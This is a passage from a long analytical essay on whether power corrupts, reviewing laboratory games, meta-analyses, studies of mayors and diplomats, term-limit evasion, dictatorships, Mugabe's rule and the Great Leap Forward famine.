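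Giurge and colleagues measured selfishness on an odd scale that counted the prosocial option as more selfish than the default. But their published counts show the same pattern. The table compares the percentage of leaders in their study who chose either antisocial option with the estimates from the first Lausanne study.

| Leader's power | 2015 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
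| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Extra options made leaders behave worse in both studies, but extra followers did so only in the first. Even the effect of options is fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small. They suggested that leaders in these sessions might have been less willing to take money from followers they could identify.

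The drop in principled reasoning is the best evidence in these experiments that power affects the mind. The dilemmas had nothing to do with the game, so greater temptation cannot explain the drop. However, leaders with three followers also tended to be in larger sessions, which might have affected their answers. Giurge and colleagues found some evidence that weaker moral reasoning made leaders more selfish, but the effect was small and no longer significant when they controlled for more participant characteristics.

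### How far this supports the word "corrupts"

The participants were mostly business students in their early twenties, playing for small sums, and most of them held power for less than an hour. *Being the boss*, a field experiment by Foulk and colleagues, suggests that the results are not limited to students. Working managers said they treated colleagues more abusively on days when the researchers had made them feel powerful. But the experiment changed only how powerful the managers felt, and it relied on their own accounts of their behavior.

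The leaders in the money games were in one respect less constrained than most real officeholders. Their followers could not refuse, complain or retaliate, and nobody could expose the leaders. But the leaders could choose only from options the researchers had written, and the worst of these left some strangers with very little money from an experiment. Someone with unchecked power outside a laboratory can invent worse options.

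A harder problem is that the games increased the temptation along with the power. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain by behaving badly, from 50 points to 150. A leader for whom the guilt of breaking the norm feels as bad as losing 100 points would turn down 50 points and accept 150. Their conscience would not have weakened, because they would have accepted 150 points from the start if they had been offered them.

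Extra followers cause a similar problem, because they divide the same total harm among more people. The antisocial option takes 60 points from a single follower, but only 20 from each of three. A leader who considers each person's loss separately, and weighs it equally with their own gain, would not take 60 from one person to gain 50, but would take 20 from each of three people to gain the same amount. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to a leader who steals public money at little cost to each taxpayer. They kept the total harm the same on purpose, because otherwise leaders with more followers would also have had more to gain.

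Both of these imaginary leaders behave worse when they gain power, although their values stay the same. If corruption means worse conduct, the experiments support the claim that power corrupts. Leaders with more options did more harm to the group in both money games, and because power was assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by worse people ending up with more of it. The evidence that power changes a person's character is much weaker. It is mainly one drop in scores on a test of moral reasoning, and the people whose scores dropped did not behave any worse.

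The distinction may matter less than it seems for predicting what a powerful person will do, because outside the laboratory greater power usually brings larger temptations and more people to spread the harm across. It matters more for deciding whom to trust. If power mainly reveals how much temptation it takes for people to misbehave, a clean record proves little about how someone will act with more power, even if they sincerely mean to behave well.

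Bendahan and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. A leader would keep exactly the same options for paying one follower throughout, while gaining more followers and more options elsewhere. If the leader began to treat the first follower worse, the reason could not be a larger temptation in that relationship or harm spread more thinly within it.

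## What the pooled studies show, and who resists

The Lausanne money games are among hundreds of studies of how power affects people. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving the larger ones more weight. Several recent meta-analyses draw on a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003.

### Why power might loosen restraint

Approach-inhibition theory begins with the circumstances of powerful people, as Guinote explains in *How Power Affects People* (2017). Powerful people control things that others want, so they encounter more rewards and opportunities than others do. They also have less to fear, because others are less able to punish them.

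According to the theory, people respond to these circumstances through two systems in the brain. The approach system directs them towards rewards, and the inhibition system interrupts what they are doing and makes them watch for danger. Power activates the approach system, so powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel more cheerful, rely more on quick judgements and act with less restraint. Powerless people have a more active inhibition system, which makes them anxious and cautious. In a meeting, the boss says whatever comes to mind, while a junior employee first considers how everyone will react.

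None of this necessarily makes anyone wicked. In one experiment that Sturm and Antonakis describe, people with power were more likely than others to move an annoying fan, although it was unclear whether they were allowed to. Moving a fan harms nobody. But people also hesitate before taking money that isn't theirs, and the theory gives no reason why power would remove hesitation only about harmless acts.

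### How large the effects are

Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025), in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, combined 1,712 results from 813 samples with 269,534 participants. They found good support for the theory that power makes people bolder and less cautious, though it increased boldness more than it reduced caution. Power influenced behaviour mainly through people's emotions, and less through what they noticed or how they thought. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there." Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risks and commit sexual harassment.

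With that many participants, even a tiny effect would be statistically significant. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) gives a better idea of how much behaviour differs. It combines 261 results from 154 papers, sorts the behaviour into four kinds, and calculates the correlation of each with power after correcting for imprecise measurement.

| Behaviour | Results | Correlation with power |
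|---|---|---|
| Constructive boldness, such as speaking up or innovating | 113 | 0.21 |
| Harmful boldness, such as dishonesty or aggression | 80 | 0.19 |
| Helping, donating and other generosity | 41 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Silence, withdrawal and submission | 27 | −0.24 |

These are small effects. In a group where half the people are powerful and half behave badly, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 60% of the powerful behaved badly, compared with 40% of the others. Before the correction for imprecise measurement, the correlation was 0.11. The harmful category is also broad, covering competitiveness and excessive corporate investment as well as corruption and bullying.

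Results vary widely around the average. Wei and Jiao estimated that the true correlation between power and harmful boldness lies between −0.17 and 0.51 in 80% of settings. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are below zero, which means that powerful people behave better than others in those settings.

Feeling powerful was also more strongly correlated with bold behaviour, good and bad combined, than holding a powerful position was (0.23 versus 0.09). Wei and Jiao think this is because a position changes people's behaviour mainly when it makes them feel powerful. But confident people may feel powerful and act boldly whatever their position, in which case the feeling may not cause the behaviour. The correlation for actual position is more relevant to the question of what high office does to people.

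### Harming more without helping less

Power is different from status, which is the respect a person gets from others. A parking inspector has some power but often little status, while a retired scientist may have high status and no power. In *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, Zhang and Wei (2024) combined 132 samples from 95 articles and found that people with more power behaved more unethically, whereas people with more status behaved less unethically. This may be because people can lose respect by behaving badly, while power can protect them from the consequences.

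*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) found that feeling powerful did not, on average, change how much people helped, though we might expect it to reduce helping if power makes people less ethical. The meta-analysis combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants whom experimenters had made to feel more or less powerful for a short time.

The effect of feeling powerful on helping seemed to depend on whether others could see the help. People who felt powerful gave 0.75 standard deviations more help when others could see it, a large difference, and 0.37 standard deviations less when nobody could, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance. Feeling powerful also made people more helpful when the request appealed to their own interests, but not when it appealed to altruism.

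The finding on visible help is shaky. It rests on only 10 of the 106 results. Four of those come from a published pair of experiments and an unpublished pair with the same numbers of participants and the same proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same people twice. For at least 20 results, they also list a confidence interval that contradicts the result, probably because of a clerical error.

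*Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports a contrary result for private generosity. The researchers looked only at helpful behaviour that could not improve the helper's status, and found that power encouraged it more than status did. Respected people may therefore behave well partly to stay respected.

Power can still increase harm without reducing help. The same person can donate more and cheat more. And if power amplifies whatever people were already inclined to do, average harm can rise while average helping stays the same. Suppose that, without power, five generous people each give a colleague $10 and steal nothing, while five selfish people each give $4 and steal $2. With power, the generous people each give $12 and still steal nothing, while the selfish people each give $2 and steal $4. The average gift is still $7, but the average theft doubles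 from $1 to $2 because the generous people already stole nothing and so could not offset the increase.

The results also depend on how researchers define helping. Sabey says that powerful people help more, while Wei and Jiao found no reliable change. But Wei and Jiao counted cooperation and sharing knowledge as constructive boldness rather than helping, and constructive boldness did increase with power.

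### How reliable the studies are

Many of these studies relied on power priming, which makes participants think about having power without giving them any. *Experts are finally learning what power does to the brain* (Taylor, 2026) credits Adam Galinsky with pioneering the usual method in 2003, in which participants write about a time when they had power. The method is cheap and easy, but prone to demand effects, where participants guess what the study is testing and act accordingly.

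Sturm and Antonakis imagine two participants who each have a chance to be selfish, one of whom has just written about being in charge and the other about what they did yesterday. The first may behave as they think a powerful person would, while the second has no such cue to follow. Any resulting difference in their behavior would look like an effect of power. Researchers often check that the priming worked by counting references to power in the essays, but this shows only that participants followed the instructions.

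A meta-analysis cannot correct this problem, because averaging studies that share a flaw does not remove it. Zhu and colleagues found similar results whether experimenters used memories, assigned roles or subtler hints such as word puzzles. That is mildly reassuring about their finding on helping, although people who are assigned a role may also behave as they think the role requires.

Publication bias is also a concern. Studies that find nothing are harder to publish, so a meta-analysis may include too many that found an effect. Wei and Jiao looked for signs of this bias and found few, but such checks can miss it. About a third of the results in Zhu and colleagues' analysis were unpublished, which makes it less vulnerable to this bias.

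A series of experiments on teamwork shows how small studies can mislead. In *When those who know do share*, Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg (2019) expected powerful people to keep useful information from their colleagues. In the first experiment, students played managers or workers and decided which clues to a buried treasure to share. The first three experiments, with 435 participants in total, largely supported the prediction. The researchers then ran two larger experiments, with 870 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance. Across all five, they found little or no evidence that power made people less willing to share, although they could have published the first three alone as another finding that power makes people selfish.

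Research on wealth has had similar trouble. In 2012 Paul Piff, Keltner and colleagues published seven studies linking high social class to unethical behaviour. Taylor still presented them as evidence about power in August 2026. He reported that people with more power and status lied more in negotiations, cheated more in a game and took more sweets from a jar intended for children. Keltner also cited a finding that BMW drivers were more likely to ignore pedestrian crossings. But when Jung, Smeets and colleagues repeated the two driving studies in 2023, they found no evidence that people in higher-status cars behaved worse. Even if the original results were sound, they may not apply to power, because a rich person does not necessarily have power over anyone. Zhang and Wei also found that power and status were associated with opposite behaviour.

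Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who admitted in 2011 that he had fabricated data, co-wrote some of the papers on power. Sturm and Antonakis cite at least three of them, including *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), which he wrote with Joris Lammers and Galinsky. It reported that powerful people condemned other people's cheating more than powerless people did, but cheated more themselves.

The publisher's abstract of that paper carries no retraction notice, and investigators found no sign that Stapel's co-authors took part in his fraud. But the finding deserves little weight until researchers with no connection to him reproduce it. The same applies to a 2009 paper by Lammers and Stapel, which reported that powerful people think about morality more in terms of rules and are less willing to make exceptions.

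### Who behaves better with power

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) provide better evidence that power can sharpen moral thinking. For *Does power corrupt or enable?*, they surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment with students, measuring moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behavior among people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behavior among those with a strong one.

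The difference seemed to come from how much people noticed the moral side of a decision. Feeling powerful made those with a strong moral identity notice it more and those with a weak one notice it less. But the experiment used power priming, so some students may have been acting out their idea of a powerful person. Someone who takes pride in being moral might imagine that person as a responsible leader and behave accordingly.

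In 2001, Serena Chen and colleagues varied power subtly by seating some participants in a high-status person's chair and others in a lower-status chair. Sturm and Antonakis report that, in the powerful position, people with a communal orientation, who focus on the needs of others, became more altruistic, while people with an exchange orientation, who keep track of what they give and receive, became more self-serving. Participants probably did not guess why they were sitting in a particular chair, but researchers have struggled to reproduce many other results that depend on such subtle cues.

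A person's status, or standing with others, may matter too. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The Destructive Nature of Power without Status*, gave participants roles that varied in both power and status, then asked them to choose tasks for a partner. Those with power but little status chose more demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog, than the other groups did. The researchers suggested that people resent having low status, and that power frees them to act on that resentment.

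People who doubt their right to power may be more careful with it. In *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, people whose power was illegitimate judged themselves more strictly than they judged others, but Stapel's involvement makes this result doubtful too. Guinote cites other evidence that people pay more attention to others' emotions when their power seems unfair or unstable. But they also feel threatened and may use their power harshly in response. Kim, Shin and Lee (2017) give their finding in the subtitle of *Built on Stone or Sand*: "The stable powerful are unethical, the unstable powerful are not." If that is right, people behave worse when nobody can take their power away.

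In a study of investment decisions that Sturm and Antonakis describe, powerful people acted less selfishly when they had to explain how they reached their decisions.

### Whether power reveals character

These results suggest that power reveals character more than it corrupts. Sabey takes this view and advises companies to choose or train the right people, because power will magnify the traits they already have. In one study that Guinote describes, researchers filmed powerful and powerless groups introducing themselves and working together. Observers who did not know which groups had power saw more variety in the personalities of the powerful people, who seemed to show more of their individual traits.

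In the second Lausanne game, honest leaders' behaviour worsened about as much as other leaders' did as they gained power, so the honesty test gave little indication of who would resist the effects of more power. This counts against the view that power reveals character. If it did, honest and dishonest leaders should behave more differently as they gain power, and the test should predict their behaviour better.

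Honesty may have been the wrong trait to test in the Lausanne game, because leaders could take their followers' money without lying. Moral identity or concern for others might have protected them where honesty did not, but nobody measured either trait in that game. However, the studies that found these traits protective relied on people's memories, the chairs they sat in and their reports of feeling powerful. The Lausanne leaders had real control over other people's money, so their behaviour is better evidence of what people do with power.

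Guinote proposes that power makes people pursue whatever goal is foremost in their minds, which would reconcile the results. That goal sometimes comes from their character and sometimes from the situation. In one set of experiments, powerful people were kinder than others in tasks about helping and more selfish in tasks that emphasised personal gain. A game that offers leaders large sums at their followers' expense makes everyone think about personal gain, including honest people.

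"Power reveals character" therefore fits the evidence better than "power makes everyone worse", but it does not mean good people are safe. A person's character includes how they would respond to temptations they have never faced, which is hard to learn in advance. Psychologists measure moral identity by asking people about themselves, and anyone who wanted great power would know which answers to give.

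## How officeholders change with long tenure and weak accountability

Leaders in the Lausanne money games held power for a single session, but a president may hold office for decades. Such long tenure could make a leader's conduct worse in at least three ways.

Officeholders' habits and self-image may change over a long tenure. A mayor who nervously accepts a small gift in the first year may think nothing of a large one in the tenth, and a leader who has won several gambles against advice may stop asking for it. Their situation may also change, which can make them act worse without changing them as people. Over time, more contractors and officials have done a mayor favours and expect help in return, and a leader can replace colleagues who might say no with loyal ones.

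### Mayors who cannot run again

Officeholders near the end of their time in office may also behave worse because they have less to lose. Brazil is a good place to test this. A 1997 constitutional amendment allowed mayors to serve two consecutive terms, and in 2003 the federal government began auditing towns it chose by public lottery. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audits to compare 270 towns with first-term mayors to 206 towns whose second-term mayors could not run again.

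Ferraz and Finan counted federal money lost to rigged contracts, inflated bills and diversion. In the town of Itapetinga, for example, officials posted calls for bids to supply school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time. On average, towns lost 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan estimate that losses were 27% lower under first-term mayors.

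Their explanation does not require anyone's character to change. A dishonest first-term mayor who sees a chance to steal an amount r must choose between taking it now and keeping the voters' trust for a second term. The mayor leaves the money alone if

r ≤ δ(μ + E)

Here μ is the amount the mayor could expect to steal in a second term, E is how much the mayor values being in office, and δ is a number below 1 that discounts future benefits. Suppose μ is $100,000, E is $20,000 and δ is 0.9. In the first term, the mayor will pass up any theft worth less than $108,000. In the second term, the same mayor can't be re-elected and so steals whatever is available. It would look to the townspeople as if office had corrupted an honest mayor.

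But second-term mayors have also had longer to learn how to steal, and unlike first-term mayors, they have won twice. Ferraz and Finan tried several comparisons to account for these differences. The table shows, for each comparison, how much more of the audited money went missing under second-term mayors.

| Comparison group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All first-term mayors, allowing for differences between towns and mayors | 2.7 |
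| First-term mayors, using close elections to compare similar towns | 2.8 to 4.7 |
| First-term mayors who went on to win re-election | 4.0 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor in the past | 3.8 |
| First-term mayors, in towns without a local newspaper or radio station | 9.8 |
| First-term mayors, in towns with one | 1.4 |

The most informative group is former mayors who had returned to office and could run again. They had experience in the job, yet they stole less than second-term mayors. Second-term mayors also did not commit more of the violations that voters rarely notice, such as storing medicine badly. They probably would have if they had become generally careless or contemptuous of rules. Ferraz and Finan accept that learning may still explain part of the gap, for instance because former mayors could have lost their contacts while out of office.

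First-term mayors also stole as much as second-term ones in towns where their party held about 55% of the council. They presumably expected to win reelection anyway, so facing voters again did little to check them.

### Favours and parking tickets

Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, came closer to measuring the effect of time in office. They compared contracts awarded by Italian towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term with contracts awarded by towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. They also used a reform that limited mayors to two terms but gave those already in office the chance of an extra one. Longer tenure led to fewer bidders and higher costs, and the winners were more often local firms or firms that had won before.

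Paying more after attracting fewer bids suggests that a town is doing something worse than rehiring a firm it knows for good reasons. Coviello and Gagliarducci thought that officials and local firms might gradually learn to collude. That would be a change in the mayor's relationships, most of which the mayor would leave behind by moving to another town. Some long-serving mayors also could not run for another term, so weaker incentives may explain part of the result.

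Evidence from diplomats in New York comes even closer to showing that officeholders themselves change. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats ignore parking fines, and over about five years they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) treated illegal parking as a small abuse of office and compared diplomats from 149 countries. Kuwait's nine diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year. Diplomats from countries with little corruption, such as Norway, left very few tickets unpaid, even though nobody could punish them.

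The city then gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98%, and Kuwait's fell to 0.15 per diplomat a year. The diplomats' character could not have improved that fast, so the drop reflects the change in incentives.

The diplomats' behavior before the crackdown reveals more about character. The longer they stayed in New York, the more tickets they left unpaid, and the proportional increase was largest among those from countries with little corruption. Fisman and Miguel write that violations rose by 8.4% with each extra month, which would mean a rise of more than fortyfold over four years. But their results table uses the logarithm of time, so the same coefficient means a rise of only about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubles. On that reading, violations would be about 38% higher in the 48th month than in the first,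 which is far more plausible.

By the same calculation, each doubling of the stay would raise violations by about 10% for diplomats from Spain, which rated well on corruption, and by about 4% for those from Nigeria, which rated badly. Fisman and Miguel think that time in a city without enforcement weakened the habits some diplomats had brought from home. The diplomats may instead have kept their scruples and learned that the tickets had no consequences. When the researchers compared each diplomat only with their own earlier behaviour, the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the diplomats themselves changed is therefore suggestive at best, and a modest penalty was enough to outweigh any such change.

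### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a doctor who became Britain's foreign secretary, believes that high office can change a leader's personality. He and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a diagnosis for this change in *Hubris Syndrome* (2009). In *The Psychologist*, Owen describes the syndrome as one that develops in people whose personalities were normal before they gained power.

Owen and Davidson list 14 signs, including contempt for advice, a messianic way of talking and a loss of contact with reality. A leader must show at least three. At least one must come from a group of five that they consider distinctive:

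- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation
- using the royal "we"
- believing that history or God will deliver a favourable verdict
- acting restlessly and recklessly
- being so sure of one's moral rightness that practical costs seem unimportant

David Owen and Jonathan Davidson read about a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, and thought that George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair had hubris syndrome. They tried to exclude leaders whose behaviour might have another medical explanation. According to Hektoen International, Owen saw some hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought he also had bipolar disorder, and judged Harry Truman, Dwight Eisenhower, Gerald Ford and Ronald Reagan unaffected.

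Owen and Davidson diagnosed leaders from a distance, using the public record and the same hindsight that distorts any diagnosis of Stalin. Contempt for advice is easier to see in a prime minister whose policy on war or peace failed than in one who ignored the same advice and succeeded. Owen had also led a party in opposition to Thatcher, so he was hardly a neutral judge. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010), he joked that defining a new syndrome 40 years after giving up clinical medicine must itself be a hubristic trait.

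In the same speech, he said that the syndrome tends to fade once a leader loses power, and that its exact relationship to narcissistic personality disorder was unknown. The fading is evidence against a lasting change in personality. A former prime minister has fewer flatterers and can no longer deploy troops, so the behaviour might disappear even if the person stayed the same. Some leaders might also have been grandiose all along and hidden it until they reached the top. Testing the same politicians early in their careers and again after years in office would help to separate these explanations.

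Owen and Davidson's proposed remedies do not depend on the diagnosis being right. According to The Psychologist, they put most hope in political systems that hold leaders accountable, for example through the two-term limit on American presidents.

### Staying past the limit

Many presidents try to evade term limits. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed every attempt since 2000, covering 234 incumbents in 106 countries. Three of the researchers, quoted in Democracy Chronicles' *How Authoritarians Subvert Constitutional Constraints*, found that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and that two-thirds of those attempts succeeded. Roughly two in nine of the presidents who reached their limit therefore stayed in office beyond it.

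Leaders who tried to stay past their term limits all used legal methods rather than ignoring the constitution outright, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. These methods included amending the limit, persuading a court to reinterpret it, and adopting a new constitution and arguing that earlier terms no longer counted. Versteeg and colleagues found that courts mostly approved the attempts, as Nicaragua's did for Daniel Ortega, although many scholars had expected courts to defend term limits. The researchers suggested that broad resistance movements might be more effective.

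*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton, 2011) found that leaders of consolidated democracies usually obey term limits. This could be because those countries choose better leaders, or because leaders there expect that an attempt to stay past the limit would fail.

The numbers show how weak a written limit can be when a president has had years to appoint judges and win over legislators. They don't show that presidents become attached to power over time, because some may have intended to stay from the beginning and others may fear prosecution once they leave.

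### How dictators gather personal control

Dictators usually face more checks early in their rule than later. Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue in *How Dictatorships Work* that a new dictator depends on the officers or party leaders who helped seize power. These allies want a share in decisions and can threaten to remove a dictator who refuses. But a failed plotter may be killed, so the threat works only if the allies trust one another enough to act together. When they are divided, the dictator can bargain with them separately and take control of promotions, the security services and the ruling party.

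Suppose a junta has ten members besides its leader, and any six of them could remove him. He replaces one member a year with a loyalist. After four years, the six remaining independent members could still remove him if they all agreed. After five years, only five remain, which is too few. Each replacement looked minor when it happened. The leader may have wanted total control from the first day, so we can't infer from his growing power that he has changed.

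The effects on everyone else are clearer. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, measured each ruler's personal power and found that repression increased as that power grew. They interpret this as cause and effect, but it is difficult to rule out that a threat to the regime sometimes prompts a ruler both to purge colleagues and to repress the public.

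Long rule may also lead to economic decline. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2014), in *The dictator effect*, argue that dictators find it harder to pursue sound economic policies the longer they stay in power. The paper attributes this to both poor information, because subjects hide the truth from a dictator, and a "winner effect", in which success changes the ruler's personality. An earlier version, on Africa and the Near East, linked long rule to rising corruption, slower growth, higher inflation and worse institutions.

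That version also suggested a cause unrelated to personality. The economist Mancur Olson compared a secure ruler to a bandit who settles in one place and leaves his victims enough to produce something worth stealing next year. An ageing dictator has fewer years left to benefit from his country's growth, and so has less reason to limit what he takes. He is in a similar position to the Brazilian mayor in a final term.

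National economic figures are not enough to tell whether a ruler has less time ahead or an inflated ego. They can also be misleading because rulers often take over during a crisis, when the economy is likely to recover whoever is in charge, and growth then slows as the recovery ends. A post on Utrecht University's Economic and Social History Blog presents Vladimir Putin's Russia as confirming that economies do worse as a ruler's tenure lengthens, because the economy recovered at first and stagnated in his second decade. But oil prices rose steeply during the first decade, which would have helped any Russian president.

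### Robert Mugabe

People often describe Robert Mugabe, who ruled Zimbabwe for 37 years, as a liberator corrupted by power. He had spent about a decade in prison for opposing white minority rule in Rhodesia, as Zimbabwe was then called. On 4 March 1980, after his party won the election that ended minority rule, he called on the country to beat its "swords into ploughshares". He said he was discussing a coalition with his rival Joshua Nkomo and wanted to bring members of other communities into the government.

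Mugabe also promised to obey the letter and spirit of the constitution. The Insider's *The 1980 speech Mugabe alluded to last night* reprints his statement that only a government that submits to the rule of law has a moral right to demand obedience from its citizens. At independence in April 1980, he spoke of full democratic rights for black and white Zimbabweans, according to NPR's *Robert Mugabe a legacy of tyrannical rule economic ruin and international isolation*.

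Mugabe's tone hardened within months. In October 1980, NZPA-Reuter's *Whites 'must accept defeat'* reported his warning that "reconciliation is not appeasement", though he added that the victors must treat the defeated fairly. He dismissed Nkomo from the cabinet in 1982. From early 1983, a North Korean-trained army brigade killed thousands of civilians, mostly in Matabeleland, where Nkomo had his strongest support. In 1987 Nkomo agreed to merge his party into Mugabe's, and Mugabe became president with much greater powers.

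In 2000, Zimbabwean voters rejected a draft constitution that Mugabe supported, and his followers soon began seizing white-owned farms. In 2008, he came second in the first round of the presidential election. His opponent, Morgan Tsvangirai, withdrew from the second round because Mugabe's supporters were attacking and killing opposition members. A new constitution in 2013 limited presidents to two terms but did not count the terms Mugabe had already served. He stayed in power until he was 93, when the army turned against him in November 2017 after he dismissed his vice-president.

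There is a reasonable case that Robert Mugabe changed in office. His early government expanded schools and health care, kept a white general in command of the armed forces, and appointed a white farmer as minister of agriculture. By 2008 he was telling crowds that only God could remove him, which is close to one of Owen and Davidson's signs of hubris syndrome.

But the killings in Matabeleland began less than three years after independence, so long tenure can't explain them. In 1976, during the war, Mugabe had said that the gun which produced the vote should remain its guarantor. He was apparently willing to use violence against rivals before he took office.

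Mugabe's circumstances changed much more clearly. In 1980 he needed white farmers to keep producing food and white officers to stay loyal, and apartheid South Africa was a dangerous neighbour. The independence settlement reserved 20 seats in parliament for whites for seven years, and for ten years it barred the government from seizing land without full compensation. Mugabe abolished the reserved seats in 1987, and the protection for landowners expired in 1990. By then Nkomo's party had also stopped opposing him.

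Either a sincere or a ruthless man in Mugabe's position would therefore have given the conciliatory speech of 1980. Mugabe may well have meant it. His later conduct is better evidence that he no longer needed to keep his promises than that he stopped being a good man, although long rule could also have made him more grandiose.

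## How rulers lose access to the truth

A ruler whose character hasn't changed can still do great harm if the people around them are afraid to report bad news. Suppose a ruler dismisses an official for reporting a poor harvest. The following year, the other officials all inflate their figures a little. A village harvests 100 tons of grain, and four officials, from the village to the capital, each add a fifth to the figure before passing it on. The ruler reads that the village harvested 207 tons. The ruler means to take only a third of the harvest but takes 69 tons, which leaves the village with 31 tons instead of 67.

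The villagers go hungry, but on paper they have plenty of grain, so the ruler suspects hoarding or sabotage rather than a failed policy. The ruler punishes more people, and the next year's figures are even less accurate.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) that dictators cannot find out whether the applause they command is sincere. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. Greek cities kept sending Nero their music prizes, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The more people fear a dictator, the less they dare to say anything displeasing, and the less the dictator knows about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that dictators have more reason to be afraid as their power grows.

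Timur Kuran, another economist, calls what the subjects are doing preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference (quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification*). Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism before 1989 misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. In December 1989, four days before his death, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, and was visibly shocked when people jeered.

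Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned Wintrobe's idea into a mathematical model. In the model, people always cheer a popular ruler. They cheer an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression. If p is the chance that the ruler is popular, judged before anyone cheers, then the chance after hearing cheers is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose p is 50%. In a mild regime where q is 10%, cheering raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 91%. In a harsh one where q is 90%, it raises the chance to only 53%, so the ruler has learned almost nothing. The ruler must either call out the security forces, perhaps needlessly, or gamble that the cheers are real.

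But Gehlbach and colleagues found that repression does not always make a ruler less secure. A very repressive ruler already has a large security force and can easily use it every time. A moderately repressive ruler is more tempted to gamble on not using force, and they think Ceaușescu did this and lost. A harsher ruler could stay both ignorant and safe, so his subjects suffer for his mistakes and he may never have to correct them. Dictators often accept ignorance in exchange for safety. In a survey of research on dictatorships, Sonin (2026) explains why they give loyalists jobs that require competence, and why they restrict the media even though this makes their own bureaucracies work less well.

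### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and merge its farms into large communes. He had first silenced cautious officials. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), he made the senior leaders Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun confess to excessive conservatism, and several provincial leaders who doubted his plans lost their posts, while enthusiasts were promoted.

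Local officials then competed to announce record harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. Between July and September 1958, the highest claimed rice yield rose from about 24 to 450 tonnes per hectare. All 22 provinces on Fan and colleagues' list exaggerated that year's grain harvest, by between 13% in Jilin and 308% in Shandong.

China's leaders knew that some of these figures were false, but not how false. In November 1958 the vice-premier responsible for agriculture discounted the reports by what he thought was a generous margin and told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tons, and at worst 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million. The leaders worried about what to do with the supposed surplus. Mao proposed planting less grain, and in 1959 farmers planted it on about 10% less land. Millions of farm workers had already left for industry.

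China's harvest fell by 15% in 1959, yet the state took more grain than before. Bernstein (2013), in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, puts the state's share at 39.7% of the crop in 1959–60, although some of this went back to the countryside. China also exported 4.16 million tons of grain in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

Officials who had reported grain that didn't exist now had to deliver it. Many accused villagers of hiding grain and beat or tortured them to find it. County officials did the same to their subordinates. Bernstein reviews archival documents that include six cases in which local authorities intercepted letters to Mao or other leaders. In one, a propaganda official in Guizhou wrote to Mao about false figures and mass starvation. The authorities subjected the official to public humiliation and hard labour.

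Most estimates of the death toll range from 15 million to 45 million. *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda, 2007) cites studies that estimated 15, 18 and 23 million. Demographers who used statistics that China released in the early 1980s estimated 27 to 30 million, according to *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (Garnaut, 2014), and the journalist Yang Jisheng endorsed a figure of 36 million. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates at least 45 million.

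Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have died without the famine. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimated toll by 650,000 for each year of famine. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011), a review of Dikötter's book, argues that his normal rate of 10 per thousand is implausibly low for such a poor country.

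Sun Jingxian, a mathematician whose work on the famine appeared in official Chinese journals from 2011, claimed that fewer than 2.5 million people had died and that most of the missing people had moved. But as Garnaut points out, even a writer who shared Sun's aims noted that the 1964 census recorded fewer people over 65 than the 1953 census had, a drop that migration within China cannot explain.

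### Peng Dehuai at Lushan

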